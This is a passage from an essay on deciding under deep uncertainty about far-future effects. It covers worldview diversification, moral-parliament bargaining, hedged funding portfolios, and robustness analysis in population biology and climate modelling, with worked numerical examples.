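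These historical examples all support broad work over detailed plans, but they support different kinds of broad work. The writer Gwern Branwen, quoted on the EA Forum, imagines an Englishman in 1500 who tries to prevent the end of the world by studying the Devil, and who would have done better to contribute to science or economic growth. Tomasik leaves growth and technology off his list because they may hasten dangers as well as the means of dealing with them. In a talk that year, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, Beckstead proposed improving people's coordination, capability, motives and information. Tomasik accepts coordination and motives but is less sure about capability and information. From much the same history, Beckstead concludes that faster growth is very likely good, partly because rising living standards tend to make societies more tolerant,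 while Tomasik considers the question open.

I would also expect a fair sample of history to include some successful specific causes.

In 1800 an altruist could have campaigned against the slave trade, which Britain banned in 1807, or promoted Edward Jenner's new smallpox vaccine. Both causes were specific, and both still look excellent. People remember successes more than failures, so these examples don't show that specific causes usually succeed, but the same bias affects the examples of broad work.

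The philosopher Toby Ord gives a different reason for caution. Most of the risk of human extinction now comes from technologies developed since the mid-20th century, so someone working directly to reduce that risk can achieve far more than a person in 1500 could. Beckstead's third condition may therefore no longer hold. Ord adds that broad causes receive tens of thousands of times as much money as narrow ones, which affects how much an extra dollar achieves but not whether its total effect is good.

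Any track record also depends on a reference class, the group of past cases treated as similar to the present one. DiGiovanni points out that philosophical reflection did well at improving human welfare over the following two centuries, but was a disaster by the standard of saving immortal souls. Today's altruists have secular goals, like the first, but the stakes they have in mind are more like those of the second. Even the record on welfare is unclear. Some dictators reflected on philosophy and arrived at utopian ideologies. Stable, prosperous societies developed factory farming, so someone who counts the welfare of farm animals may not think the past two centuries went well.

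The larger difficulty is that the altruist in 1800 succeeded over two centuries, whereas today's altruists want to improve the entire long-run future. We can explain why peace and reflection helped people after 1800, because how well people lived depended largely on human needs and ordinary economic and social forces. DiGiovanni argues that the value of the far future may depend on quite different things, such as how superintelligent machines colonise space.

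Even weak evidence from past success can justify a project if the other considerations cancel out, but not if nobody can tell whether they favour it. Suppose a project's expected value lies between −20 and 25, depending on which assignment in the probability set one uses. If its good track record adds 1 to each figure, the range becomes −19 to 26, so some assignments still give a negative expected value. The record would have to add more than 20 to make every value positive, and it is hard to see how a record of two centuries on one planet could justify that much.

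### Heuristics and the accuracy of simple rules

Two years before their paper on robustness, Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, defended simple rules without claiming that anyone knows which actions are best. They ask how people should go about deciding, and begin with three cases:

- Someone with a billion dollars to give away should gather a lot of evidence and build detailed models of projects meant to improve the long-run future, then compare these with work on health and poverty.
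- Someone with 500 dollars should let a better-informed organisation decide or, failing that, do a hurried version of the same research.
- Someone wondering whether to get out of bed should decide quickly on the basis of the short-term consequences.

Thorstad and Mogensen think these answers are fairly clear even though the long-run effects of each choice are not. A good way of deciding is also different from a good decision. They describe an investor who buys the best available shares but does so irrationally, because mysterious voices recommend them.

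A heuristic is a simple rule that uses only some of the available information. It saves effort and can also be more accurate than a method that uses more information. For example, people who recognise only one of two tennis players do quite well by predicting that this player will win.

The statistical explanation divides a model's average error on new cases into three parts:

expected error = irreducible error + bias² + variance.

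Irreducible error comes from noise that no model can predict. Bias is a model's tendency to give answers that are systematically too high or too low. Variance is how much its answers change when someone fits it to a different sample. A model of how long cars last should include the make and design. Adding the driver's weight may reduce the bias slightly, but it also raises the variance by letting the model fit more accidental patterns in the sample.

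Suppose the irreducible error is 4. A simple model with a bias of 2 and a variance of 1 has an expected error of 4 + 4 + 1 = 9. A complex model with a bias of 1 and a variance of 6 has an expected error of 11, so the simple one predicts better. With ten times as much data, the variances might fall to 0.1 and 0.6, which would make the errors 8.1 and 5.6, and the complex model would be better. Simple rules therefore have an advantage when data are scarce, provided they aren't too biased.

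Data about the far future are extremely scarce. Thorstad and Mogensen add that long-run models need many variables and assumptions, as well as estimates of inputs that people can't observe, such as the speed of future spacecraft. The same lack of data also makes it impossible to check whether a simple rule would do better. Statisticians normally test a model on cases they did not use to build it, but nobody has observed the effects of any action over a thousand years. Thorstad and Mogensen do not claim that less information is always better, and they still think donors with large resources can probably improve their decisions by building detailed models.

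DiGiovanni replies in the forum post *Why expect “heuristics” to be robust to unknown unknowns?* that intuitions about which procedures work well are extremely unreliable when the goal is to improve the far future. DiGiovanni also calls the trade-off between bias and variance irrelevant when the problem is that the model leaves out the wrong things. That is slightly too strong, because a missing factor shows up in the formula as bias. But if both models miss the same factor and each has a bias of 100, the simple model's error is only slightly lower (10,005 versus 10,010), and neither model is useful.

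The defence of simple rules is most convincing for small decisions, where saving effort is reason enough to use them. *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* observes that it makes sense to buy the first satisfactory apple in a shop, but not obviously the first satisfactory orchard. The paper also notes that evolution has shaped many of the simple rules that individuals use, whereas institutions have to learn theirs. Neither evolution nor institutional learning has had a chance to select rules for their effects over many centuries.

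### Assuming that most choices matter little

One entrant in the 2026 competition defends simple arguments without relying on counting steps. They consider a random decision and two random actions, and ask about the difference between the actions' total effects. Before any evidence, this difference is as likely to be positive as negative, since swapping the two actions reverses its sign. The entrant then assumes the difference has a small variance, meaning it is typically no larger than the range of well-being one person might experience.

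If that range is one unit and the difference has a standard deviation of 1, the probability of a difference of *k* units or more, in either direction, is at most 1/*k*², whatever the shape of the distribution. Thorstad and Mogensen cite an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. If a life is worth about one unit, the probability of a difference that large is at most one in 10¹⁶ under this assumption. Vague arguments for enormous effects can hardly change such a prior.

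The entrant applies the assumption separately to different parts of an action's effects. Suppose a donation for mosquito nets is estimated to save one life, with an error of 0.3. It might also affect the far future by a million lives, with an error of a million. With a bell-curve prior, Bayesian shrinkage reduces the first estimate to 0.92 lives and the second to one millionth of a life. The donor can then act on the measured benefit and ignore the rest.

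The entrant calls the assumption a pragmatic choice and doesn't claim to have evidence for it. There may be no correct prior, and some priors make good decisions about the long run impossible. The entrant compares this to a gambler who has seen 99 red balls from a box of 100, each either red or blue. If the gambler's prior favours simple patterns, the last ball is over 99 per cent likely to be red. If it treats every arrangement of colours as equally likely, the chance is 50 per cent, however many red balls the gambler has seen. Only the first of these priors lets the gambler learn from the earlier balls, so the gambler may as well adopt it.

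The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a gambler who bets on red at even odds loses nothing on average if the colours really are independent, while a donor who wrongly assumes that long-run effects are small may do a great deal of harm. DiGiovanni had already made this objection to similar wagers, which work only if the possibilities one sets aside would make every option about equally good. If those possibilities instead leave unsettled which option is better, we can't assume that ignoring them is harmless.

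DiGiovanni's objection to counting steps, on the other hand, does not apply to the essay. The objection is that nobody has shown the complex effects to be small in total, and the entrant simply assumes that they are. The essay also answers DiGiovanni's complaint that "ignore the problem" is too vague to follow, because the prior determines which arguments to discount and by how much. The demand for a reason to think that the rule leads to better outcomes remains unmet, because a pragmatic choice does not provide one.

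The assumption is also hard to reconcile with Greaves's road-crossing example, in which a few seconds' delay may make an enormous difference to what actually happens. It is more plausible as a claim about expected differences, but those are what is in dispute. Assuming a small variance can also lead us to discount good evidence. Under Karnofsky's formula, even a programme estimated to save 1,000 lives, give or take 100, would seem to do almost no good. A distribution that makes extreme values more likely would avoid this, but it would also give speculative arguments more influence.

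Finally, the symmetry holds only for two actions picked at random. Once the donor knows that one action is buying mosquito nets and the other is keeping the money, the prior for the long-run effects need not be centred on zero. As with Karnofsky's adjustment, the sign of a very uncertain estimate then depends mostly on where the donor centres the prior.

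## Dividing resources among worldviews

Worldview diversification is the policy of dividing resources among several worldviews instead of backing only the one that looks best. A worldview is a package of contestable moral and empirical assumptions that favours certain causes. A donor who can't decide which prior or moral view to trust can, with enough money, support the most promising projects under each. The best-known funder to follow this policy is Coefficient Giving, a large American grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy.

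### Hens, people and the best guess

Karnofsky (2016), in *Worldview Diversification (2016)*, explained the policy with a comparison between malaria nets and campaigns to free hens from cages. GiveWell's estimate at the time was that the nets could prevent the loss of a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns aimed at food companies spared more than 200 hens per dollar. If each hen then has two years of life that are 25 per cent better, a dollar buys

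200 × 2 × 0.25 = 100 hen-years,

or one for each cent. Someone who values a hen's year as highly as a person's should conclude that the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good as the nets. Someone who values people 100 times as much should still prefer the campaigns by a factor of 100, and someone who thinks that hens don't matter at all should give them nothing. The two causes are about equally good only if a human year is worth about 10,000 hen-years, and Karnofsky thinks it unlikely that the right ratio falls so close to the break-even point.

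One of the two causes is therefore probably much better than the other, which seems to be a reason to fund only the one that looks better. Investors diversify because losing everything would ruin them, but a philanthropist who backs the wrong cause just does no good that time. Karnofsky accepts this and says that his organisation aims to be neutral about risk, but he has other reasons for dividing the money.

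Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, the funder's current statement, lists four worldviews:

- Global Health and Wellbeing favours measurable improvements, often for some of the world's poorest people.
- Global Catastrophic Risk favours preventing unlikely events that would do extraordinary harm.
- Scientific and Technological Progress favours better research and innovation, whose benefits build on one another.
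- The Animal-Inclusive worldview extends moral concern to animals.

### Four reasons to divide

The most practical reason for dividing resources is diminishing returns. Karnofsky guessed that tens of millions of dollars a year would pay for the best opportunities in a field such as farm animal welfare, and that beyond this point ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget does 5 units of good in the best one and 1 unit in each of the others. An equal split does 5 + 9 = 14 units, while putting the whole budget into the best worldview does 2 × 5 = 10. The equal split does less good once the best worldview is more than nine times as good as the others, and Karnofsky says that the argument fails when the gap is orders of magnitude.

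Dividing resources also preserves option value, because a funder with staff and contacts in several fields can expand quickly in any of them if it changes its mind. But this supports keeping a small presence in each field more than giving each a large budget. According to Karnofsky, most of the benefit from staff comes from one full-time specialist with some help from colleagues.

Karnofsky's third reason is an imagined agreement. Ten people with different values negotiate behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which of them will end up rich. They could agree that whoever gets the money will share it among all ten people's causes. With the returns just described, a rich person who keeps everything does 2 units of good for their own cause, and one who shares does 1. Without the agreement, each person has a 10 per cent chance of 2 units for their cause and a 90 per cent chance of none,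 an average of 0.2. With it, each can count on 1 unit. If returns were linear, so that twice the money always did twice the good, the average would be the same either way and the agreement would only reduce risk.

In its current statement, Coefficient Giving no longer uses the veil of ignorance and puts most weight on incommensurability, the idea that some values have no shared scale. For example, one person may measure good by adding up the welfare of all sentient beings, while another cares most about bonds between people alive today. On this view, they disagree about what kind of thing matters, and no exchange rate between their values would settle the disagreement. The funder therefore generally allocates money according to how credible it finds each worldview, and accepts that this will not maximise good by any single standard. It also concedes that the claim of incommensurability is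 controversial.

These reasons fit together less well than they seem to. The argument from diminishing returns requires adding up units of good from different worldviews, which makes no sense if the units are incommensurable. Karnofsky noticed this in 2016 and was unsure how far it made sense to think in those terms. The veil of ignorance argument avoids this problem because it depends on an agreement that each person judges only by their own values, but nobody has actually made that agreement.

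Karnofsky thinks an ordinary donor, such as someone giving $100,000 a year, should not diversify in this way, because that amount will rarely exhaust the best opportunities in a field.

### The arithmetic of a split

Suppose a funder gives worldview A a credence of 60 per cent and worldview B a credence of 40 per cent, and can measure the good done under both on a common scale. Returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of a cause's money adds the same amount of good. Let *x* be the share of the budget that goes to A, and let *s* be A's stakes, the amount of good that a doubling does under A compared with B. Then

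expected value = 0.6 × *s* × ln(*x*) + 0.4 × ln(1 − *x*),

and the best share for A is

*x* = 0.6*s* / (0.6*s* + 0.4).

If the stakes are equal, *s* is 1 and A gets 60 per cent, which matches the funder's credence. If A's stakes are 1,000 times larger, A gets 600/600.4, or 99.9 per cent. With linear returns, the expected value is 0.6*sx* + 0.4(1 − *x*), so the funder should give everything to A if *s* is above two thirds and everything to B if it is below.

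Karnofsky's guess that ten times the money does twice the good gives a third curve, if it holds at every level of spending.

| Returns | A's share, equal stakes | A's share, stakes 1,000 times larger |
|---|---:|---:|
| Logarithmic | 60% | 99.9% |
| Ten times the money does twice the good | 64% | over 99.99% |
| Linear | 100% | 100% |

Diminishing returns can justify a fairly even split between worldviews with similar stakes, but they do little to keep most resources from going to a worldview with enormous stakes. Based on estimates of the number of future lives, the stakes of preventing extinction can easily be more than 1,000 times those of global health.

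A funder who divides money by credence alone reaches the same split as someone who thinks the stakes are equal. If the values are incommensurable, the funder can deny having compared the stakes. Someone who believes that trillions of future lives depend on the budget will not be satisfied with this, because the policy still leaves 40 per cent of the money elsewhere. The best reply is probably that very large claims about stakes are too unreliable to determine the whole budget, which is also the reason for capping weights in cluster thinking.

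### Where to draw the boundaries

A funder also has to decide what counts as one worldview. If three worldviews get equal shares and someone splits the one about animals into farmed animals and wild animals, the share for animals rises from a third to a half without anyone changing their mind. Dividing money in proportion to credence avoids this if the funder also splits the original credence between the two parts. But it is harder to judge what credence a worldview deserves when it combines separate claims.

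A worldview that favours helping poor people alive today seems to combine the claims that future people matter less and that animals matter less. Someone who accepted the first claim but rejected the second would have no reason to put people's suffering ahead of that of a much larger number of hens. Critics can reasonably say that the two claims are grouped together because charities for the global poor exist, and that no moral principle connects them.

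A funder could instead divide money among reducing suffering, reliably building up human abilities, and long shots with a very large possible payoff. Malaria nets would then belong in the second group, because healthy children grow up to work, learn and help others. Pain relief for dying patients would move to the first group and compete with campaigns for hen welfare. This division is more principled, but it makes the case for global health depend on its long-run benefits, and the argument about population puts those benefits in doubt.

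Coefficient Giving says that its list of four worldviews isn't exhaustive, and that the four differ in their theories of how change happens as well as in their moral priorities. The differences over how change happens limit the argument from incommensurable values, which can't justify dividing resources between two people who want the same thing and disagree only about whether clinics or laboratories will achieve more of it. Those two disagree about facts, so they already have a common scale.

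### Trades that fixed budgets prevent

*A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (Sempere 2023) argues that fixed budgets waste opportunities even by the funder's own standards. Suppose global health and animal welfare each have a fixed annual budget. In the first year, the last million dollars in the health budget buys 10 units of health, while an extra million for animals would buy 30 units of animal welfare. In the second year, a million dollars buys 30 units of health or 10 of animal welfare.

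The funder could move a million from health to animal welfare in the first year and move it back in the second. Health would lose 10 units and then gain 30, and animal welfare would gain 30 and then lose 10. Both causes would end up 20 units ahead, without the funder having to weigh animal welfare against human health.

The fixed budgets also imply inconsistent exchange rates. By choosing 10 units of health over 30 of animal welfare in the first year, the funder acts as if a unit of health were worth at least three units of animal welfare. In the second year, it acts as if a unit of health were worth at most a third of a unit of animal welfare.

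Sempere cites a 2017 Open Philanthropy post suggesting that the organisation had this problem. The post proposed separate pots of money, each with its own standards. It also suggested making an exception when the funder could give up a modest, ordinary amount of good according to one worldview for a huge and unusual amount according to another. Sempere considers this inelegant and would rather estimate the relative value of work in different causes, which might cost a foundation with tens of billions of dollars less than $10 million. Sempere admits that such estimates are very rudimentary for speculative work on the long-term future.

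Stable budgets have some merit, because charities can't easily hire and train people if their funding doubles one year and halves the next. The total available for giving also changes, so a funder has good reason to turn down a grant in a lean year that it would have made in a rich one. But neither point is a reason to leave the money in place when the managers of both causes expect their causes to gain from a swap, even after accounting for the disruption. The swap does require the funder to predict next year's opportunities and next year's managers to honour the deal.

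### Parliaments and bargaining

Philosophers often picture moral uncertainty as a parliament in which imaginary delegates represent different moral theories. The simplest version gives each theory money in proportion to its credence and lets its delegates spend it as they like. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant call this principle Proportionality. They find it intuitive but say no existing account of moral uncertainty supports it.

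Proportionality also gives bad advice in some cases. In one example, 10 giraffes are in one flooding mine shaft and 20 canaries are in another. Blocking a shaft saves the animals inside and drowns the others, while leaving both open saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. Someone is equally torn between the view that all the animals count the same, which favours saving the canaries, and the view that a canary counts for a quarter of a giraffe, which favours saving the giraffes. Proportionality implies that they should put half their effort into blocking each shaft. That would wash debris into both and kill every animal, which is the worst result on either view.

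Kaczmarek and colleagues respond by letting the delegates bargain. The best-known model of bargaining, due to the mathematician John Nash, picks the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains compared with what they would get if they failed to agree. When the parties have different credences, each gain is raised to the power of its credence. For worldviews A and B, with linear returns, no shared interests and nothing for anyone without a deal, the funder maximises

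*x*^0.6 × (1 − *x*)^0.4.

The best share for A is again 60 per cent. This time, multiplying A's stakes by 1,000 makes no difference, because it multiplies the product by the same factor for every split. This kind of bargaining therefore doesn't need a common scale. But even a difference in stakes that everyone agreed was real would have no effect on the split.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises donors, built the Moral Parliament Tool, which lets people compare several ways of combining moral views. The organisation's researchers used a 2019 survey of effective altruists to fill a parliament in which two thirds of the delegates were utilitarians. They then examined how this parliament would fund nine hypothetical projects, three each in global health and development, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks.

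| Method | Projects that received the money |
|---|---|
| Follow the theory with the highest credence | Global catastrophic risks |
| Maximise the credence-weighted average of the theories' scores | Shrimp welfare and AI risk |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | Several causes, but little for standard global health projects |
| Let each theory spend its share, with or without Nash bargaining | The widest spread |

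Rethink Priorities' later paper, *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization*, held the moral credences and the facts fixed and changed only the method of dividing the money. Each of the three cause areas received at least 75 per cent of the money under at least one method. Approval voting required a threshold for how close a division had to be to a theory's ideal for that theory's delegates to approve it, and the researchers found no natural place to set that threshold. Robust satisficing has the same difficulty, because it requires deciding what is good enough.

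The results also depended on which projects were included. Adding one project on less cruel pest control substantially changed the result under the Borda method, which awards points for each place in a ranking. The projects and their scores are hypothetical, so the results are not evidence about which cause is best. They do suggest that a funder could settle how much credence to give each moral view and still have most of the decision left to make.

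In May 2026, Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which uses a more detailed version of this approach with real money. The fund scores other charitable funds directly against one another under several worldviews. In the launch announcement, Rethink Priorities criticises the usual practice of fixing a budget for each cause and then looking for the best projects within it. According to its *Methodology*, the model allocates a notional $200 million in steps of $2 million and lowers a fund's score as it receives more. The final split is a weighted average of the results from six methods of combining worldviews, because the researchers are unsure which method is right. Averaging keeps any one method from dominating, though both the weights and the choice to average are further judgements.

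Rethink Priorities' *Cross cause fund our first distribution round* reports that the fund has paid out just over $700,000 in total, far less than $200 million and hardly enough to exhaust the funding opportunities in any of the causes. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* says the fund treats each gift as part of what one much larger donor gives. That is a sensible way to think about diminishing returns, but it doesn't quite support splitting each gift. If many donors together are giving too little to one cause, a small donor who wants to correct the total should give to that cause alone.

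### Paying for both sides

Splitting money works best when each worldview's preferred project is harmless by the standards of the others. A person who thinks hens don't matter will regard campaigns for hens as wasteful but not harmful. When people disagree about whether an effect is good or bad, they may pay to undo each other's work.

Kaczmarek and colleagues give the example of Jane, who gives equal credence to two theories about creating people. One implies that she should fund a fertility programme because happy lives add value, and the other that she should fund contraception because creating people wrongs them. If she divides her savings equally, one programme adds two births and the other prevents two, so she achieves no more than if she had kept the money. If her credences were 70 and 30 per cent and she divided her savings accordingly, 60 per cent of the money would still cancel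 out.

Suppose that spending all of Jane's money on either programme would do 10 units of good under one theory and 10 units of harm under the other, while spending it all on malaria nets would do 2 units of good under both. Splitting the money equally between the programmes would score zero under both theories. Imaginary delegates would end up with this worse result if each funded their own favourite, but they would agree on the nets if they bargained. Kaczmarek and colleagues think that Jane should give everything to the nets, although neither theory ranks them first.

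Their solution depends on nets being good according to both theories. That may not hold when total consequences are considered, because it is unclear whether nets raise or lower the population, and the theories differ on which would be better. Bargaining helps when all sides regard some compromise as an improvement, but complex cluelessness makes it hard to be sure that any project qualifies.

The Cross-Cause Fund's model gives less weight to effects whose sign is uncertain. Each worldview has a cluelessness factor between 0 and 1 for each of six periods, from the first few years to beyond 500 years. A factor of 1 counts the estimated effects in full, and 0 leaves them out. Suppose a project does 2 units of good in its first decade and an estimated 100 units after 500 years. With a factor of 0.01 for the later period, it scores 3. If the later effect is really 100 units of harm, the score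 should have been 1.

The project looks good either way only because the factor is so small. At 0.05 the two scores would be 7 and −3. The factor limits how much a doubtful estimate can matter, but the analyst still has to supply the estimate's sign. Setting the factor to 0 is simple and may be reasonable, but the analyst would then be choosing between projects as if their distant effects were equal. According to the argument for cluelessness, nobody has grounds for assuming this.

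### A hedge made from Q and R

Sometimes a funder can combine two projects that might each do harm into a portfolio that does good in every model it considers. For the hypothetical foundation, Q and R are such a pair, because each does good in the one model where the other does harm. If the foundation spends a quarter of its budget on Q and the rest on R, its score in M1 is

0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × (−5) = 1.25,

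and the same calculation gives a positive score in the other four models.

| Portfolio | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | M5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Q alone | 20 | 15 | 12 | 5 | −15 |
| R alone | −5 | 2 | 15 | 10 | 6 |
| 25% Q, 75% R | 1.25 | 5.25 | 14.25 | 8.75 | 0.75 |
| 40% P, 60% R | 37 | 25.2 | 5 | −2 | −16.4 |
| 8% P, 92% R | 3.4 | 6.64 | 13 | 7.6 | 1.52 |

The foundation can be sure the mixture is better than doing nothing even if it doesn't know how probable each of the five models is. It also doesn't need to put the models' scores on a common scale. If every score in M1 were 1,000 times larger, the mixture's score there would still be positive.

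A hedge of this kind differs from worldview diversification. Suppose the foundation appoints one adviser for each model and gives each a fifth of the budget. The advisers for M1 and M2 would choose P, and the other three would choose R. The resulting portfolio, 40 per cent P and 60 per cent R, does harm in M4 and M5, so dividing the budget equally among worldviews does not ensure that the whole portfolio avoids harm in every model.

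Bargaining could fix this, depending on what happens if the advisers fail to agree. If the money then goes unspent, Nash's rule gives about 8 per cent to P and 92 per cent to R, a split with positive value in all five models. In its worst model, this portfolio does better than the mixture of Q and R, even though P is the riskiest project, because a small amount of P does a lot of good in M1. But if each adviser can instead spend a fifth of the budget alone, no change to the 40/60 split would be acceptable to all five, and the harm in M4 and M5 remains.

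The mixture of Q and R is safer than P, but it averages 6.05 across the models, compared with 16 for P. If M1 is correct, the foundation gives up nearly all of the 100 units that P would have produced. The mixture is better than doing nothing, but whether the foundation should prefer it to P remains open.

The calculation assumes linear returns, so a quarter of Q's budget produces a quarter of its good and a quarter of its harm. If effects instead grew with the square root of spending, a quarter of the money would produce half the effect, and the same mixture would score −2.3 in M5. The foundation could fix this by cutting Q's share to a tenth. If Q needed at least half the budget to get started, no fix would be possible.

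The foundation also has to know the payoffs quite accurately, because the share for Q must be between 20 and about 28.6 per cent. If Q's loss in M5 were 18 instead of 15, the quarter share would only break even there, and if the loss were 24 or more, no mixture of Q and R would be positive in every model. The two projects must not interfere with each other, and the list of models must be complete, since a hedge against five possibilities may be useless against an unlisted sixth. Finally, the foundation has to accept that good done by one project can make up for harm done by the other, even when different people are affected. Someone who thinks harming people is wrong in itself may not accept this.

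Mosquito nets show how much the second assumption matters. A donor who worries about their effect on population could also fund contraception, hoping to cancel that effect while still saving lives. Suppose the nets save 100 children and the evidence is consistent with any change in population from 20 fewer people to 60 more. Enough contraception to prevent 20 births moves this range to between 40 fewer and 40 more. Changing the amount of contraception shifts the range without narrowing it, so the donor still doesn't know whether the population will rise or fall.

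## What it means for most models to agree

Few actions do good in every model, even when a funder combines several, so people often settle for one that does good in most. If an action does good in four models out of five, that agreement can be evidence that the four are right, provided the models are all imperfect ways of estimating the same thing. But when the models describe rival possibilities, the number that agree matters only if it reflects how likely those possibilities are.

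### Levins and robust theorems

The biologist Richard Levins made the classic case for trusting agreement between models in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). He explained that a faithful model of wild populations might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements. Every usable model therefore contained false simplifications, and it was often unclear whether a result came from the biology or from the simplifications. Levins suggested using several models that shared a biological assumption but simplified in different ways. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", and he called a result that appeared in all of the models a "robust theorem".

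One of Levins's robust theorems is that species in uncertain environments evolve to live in a wide range of conditions. It followed from three models, one with two distinct environments, one with a continuous range of environments, and one that added simple genetics.

Levins also gave an example of agreement that meant little. Two different models imply that species with a higher growth rate have smaller populations on average. In both, a high growth rate makes a population recover faster when it is small, but also crash faster when it exceeds what the environment can support. Nobody had meant to assume the second effect, and it may not occur in nature. Adding steady losses to predators can reverse the result. In the simpler model, the population then settles at

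*K*(1 − *p*/*r*),

where *K* is the number the environment can support, *p* is the rate of loss to predators and *r* is the growth rate. If *K* is 1,000 and *p* is 0.1, raising *r* from 0.2 to 0.5 increases the population from 500 to 800.

In 1993 the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober objected that agreement proves very little. If one of the models is known to be true and all of them imply a result, the result must be true. But if all the models are false, or nobody knows whether any is true, their agreement establishes nothing. Biologists are nearly always in one of these last two situations.

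In *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, Levins (1993) replied that most scientific models are partly true and partly false. Suppose each model combines a core assumption *C* with a different simplification, *V*₁, *V*₂ and so on, and each combination implies the same result. If the simplifications cover every plausible alternative, then *C* implies the result by itself. If they cover only some of the alternatives, the models still give some reason to think that it does. Scientists must then use observation to find out whether *C* is true.

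Levins's reply seems right, but it means agreement is weaker evidence than the slogan about independent lies suggests. Agreement shows what follows from the core, and evidence for the core has to come from elsewhere. Weisberg (2006), in *Robustness Analysis*, argues that robust theorems still have some confirmation even without direct evidence. The philosopher Aki Lehtinen similarly holds that agreement confirms a result indirectly, by strengthening its connection to assumptions that have their own support, but need not make the result highly probable.

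Agreement among models doesn't test the assumptions they share, which is a serious limitation for anyone thinking about the far future. A donor might build ten models in which malaria nets improve the next thousand years, varying the speed of economic growth, the birth rate and the climate. If all ten assume that richer societies are safer, their agreement may show that the conclusion follows from this assumption under many conditions, but it can't show that richer societies will be safer in 500 years.

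### Independent mistakes

The philosopher William Wimsatt gave a simple mathematical reason to trust agreement. If each of *n* methods has a probability *p* of misleading us, and their failures are independent, then the probability that all of them mislead us is

*pⁿ*.

If three methods each fail 20 per cent of the time, and their failures are independent, all three fail together 0.8 per cent of the time and all three succeed 51.2 per cent of the time. Suppose the question has two possible answers that seemed equally likely beforehand. If all three methods agree, the probability that their shared answer is wrong is 0.008/(0.008 + 0.512), or about 1.5 per cent.

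Now suppose that each method still fails 20 per cent of the time, but there is a 10 per cent chance that a shared flaw makes them all wrong. When three methods agree, the probability that they are wrong is about 14 per cent, not much better than the 20 per cent for a single method. When ten agree, it rises to about 27 per cent, because ten methods without a shared flaw would usually include at least one that disagreed, so perfect agreement is evidence of a flaw.

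Climate scientists face this problem with the computer models they use to project warming. In *When Climate Models Agree*, Parker (2011) examines several arguments that agreement among these models shows a prediction is likely to be true, or at least justifies much more confidence in it, and finds that none succeeds for present-day climate models. This conclusion doesn't affect the other evidence for global warming. The philosopher Corey Dethier reports an apparent consensus that such agreement does little to confirm hypotheses about the future, but expects other ways of using the same models to be more informative.

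### The ancestry of climate models

One reason to doubt agreement among climate models is that modelling centres build new versions from old ones and borrow code from each other. *Climate model genealogy*, a study of the CMIP5 generation of climate models, found that most were strongly tied to their predecessors and that some also shared ideas and code with other models.

*Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity* (Kuma, Bender and Jönsson, 2022) traces these relationships in more detail. According to the science magazine Eos, its family tree covers 167 models, 114 of them from three generations of the main international comparison project (CMIP3, CMIP5 and CMIP6). The paper focuses on the code for atmospheric physics, especially clouds, which probably contributes most to disagreement about how much the planet will warm. The models fall into 12 main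 families.

Some model families have added entries much faster than independent ideas. The *Supplement for 'Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks'* (2022) lists 3 entries for the CCM family in CMIP3, 17 in CMIP5 and 32 in CMIP6, counting different configurations and resolutions separately. An average that weights every entry equally counts code from this family 32 times in CMIP6.

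Related models also tend to give similar results. Kuma and colleagues compared climate sensitivity, among other results. Their measure comes from simulations that suddenly quadruple the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere and record the warming after 150 simulated years (Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium, 2024). The CMIP5 and CMIP6 generations of models differ in sensitivity, but giving weight to families or to distinct code, instead of to individual models, narrows the gap. Some of the apparent difference therefore seems to come from how often each family appears.

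Climate modellers can at least inspect the code, whereas nobody has a comparable family tree for arguments about the far future.

### Ruling out other explanations

Full independence is too strict a requirement, however, and some of the best examples of agreement in science lack it. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains from the plant *Clarkia pulchella* moving in water. He first thought the motion might be peculiar to this pollen, but pollen from other plants moved too. To test whether the cause was a sexual drive in pollen or a vital force in living matter, he tried powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and saw the same motion. Later scientists changed the liquid, the container and the lighting, and the physicist Jean Perrin eventually cited the whole series as evidence that the motion came from unseen movements within the liquid.

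Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, points out that these experiments were far from independent. Many used the same liquid and similar equipment, so a fault in one would often have affected the others. They were valuable because of specific differences between them. On Schupbach's account, another method adds support when it could rule out an explanation of the result that earlier methods left open. The new method should give the same result if the favoured explanation is correct, but not if the rival is.

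How much support this adds depends on how plausible the rival was. Suppose the favoured explanation has a probability of 40 per cent, its main rival also has 40 per cent, and all other explanations together have 20 per cent. The new result is certain on the favoured explanation, impossible on the rival, and has an even chance on the others. After the result, the favoured explanation has a probability of

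0.4 / (0.4 + 0 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8.

If the rival had started at 2 per cent and the others at 58, the same calculation would have given 58 per cent. Repeating an experiment adds no evidence if its result could not have been different.

The account gives a useful test for models of long-run effects. Suppose five models imply that promoting peace lowers the risk of human extinction, and a critic says this is only because they all assume that peace slows weapons research. We would learn more from a sixth model without that assumption than from five more with it. If the sixth model contradicted the others, we would at least learn what the conclusion depends on. In *Robustness analysis*, Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023) similarly argue that it is valuable to find that a result is not robust. In one of Schupbach's examples, early electron microscope images seemed to show a bag-shaped structure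 in bacteria. Biologists realised that the structure was not real when they found that it depended on how they prepared the sample.

### When at most one model can be right

Schupbach thinks this account applies to models as well as experiments. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, argues that the account fails when scientists use models with incompatible assumptions to predict something about the real world. For example, two climate models may represent clouds in ways that can't both be correct. If the difference matters to the prediction, at most one model can be right for the right reasons, so they can't agree because both are reliable. If it doesn't matter, the second model was bound to agree with the first, so its agreement rules nothing out.

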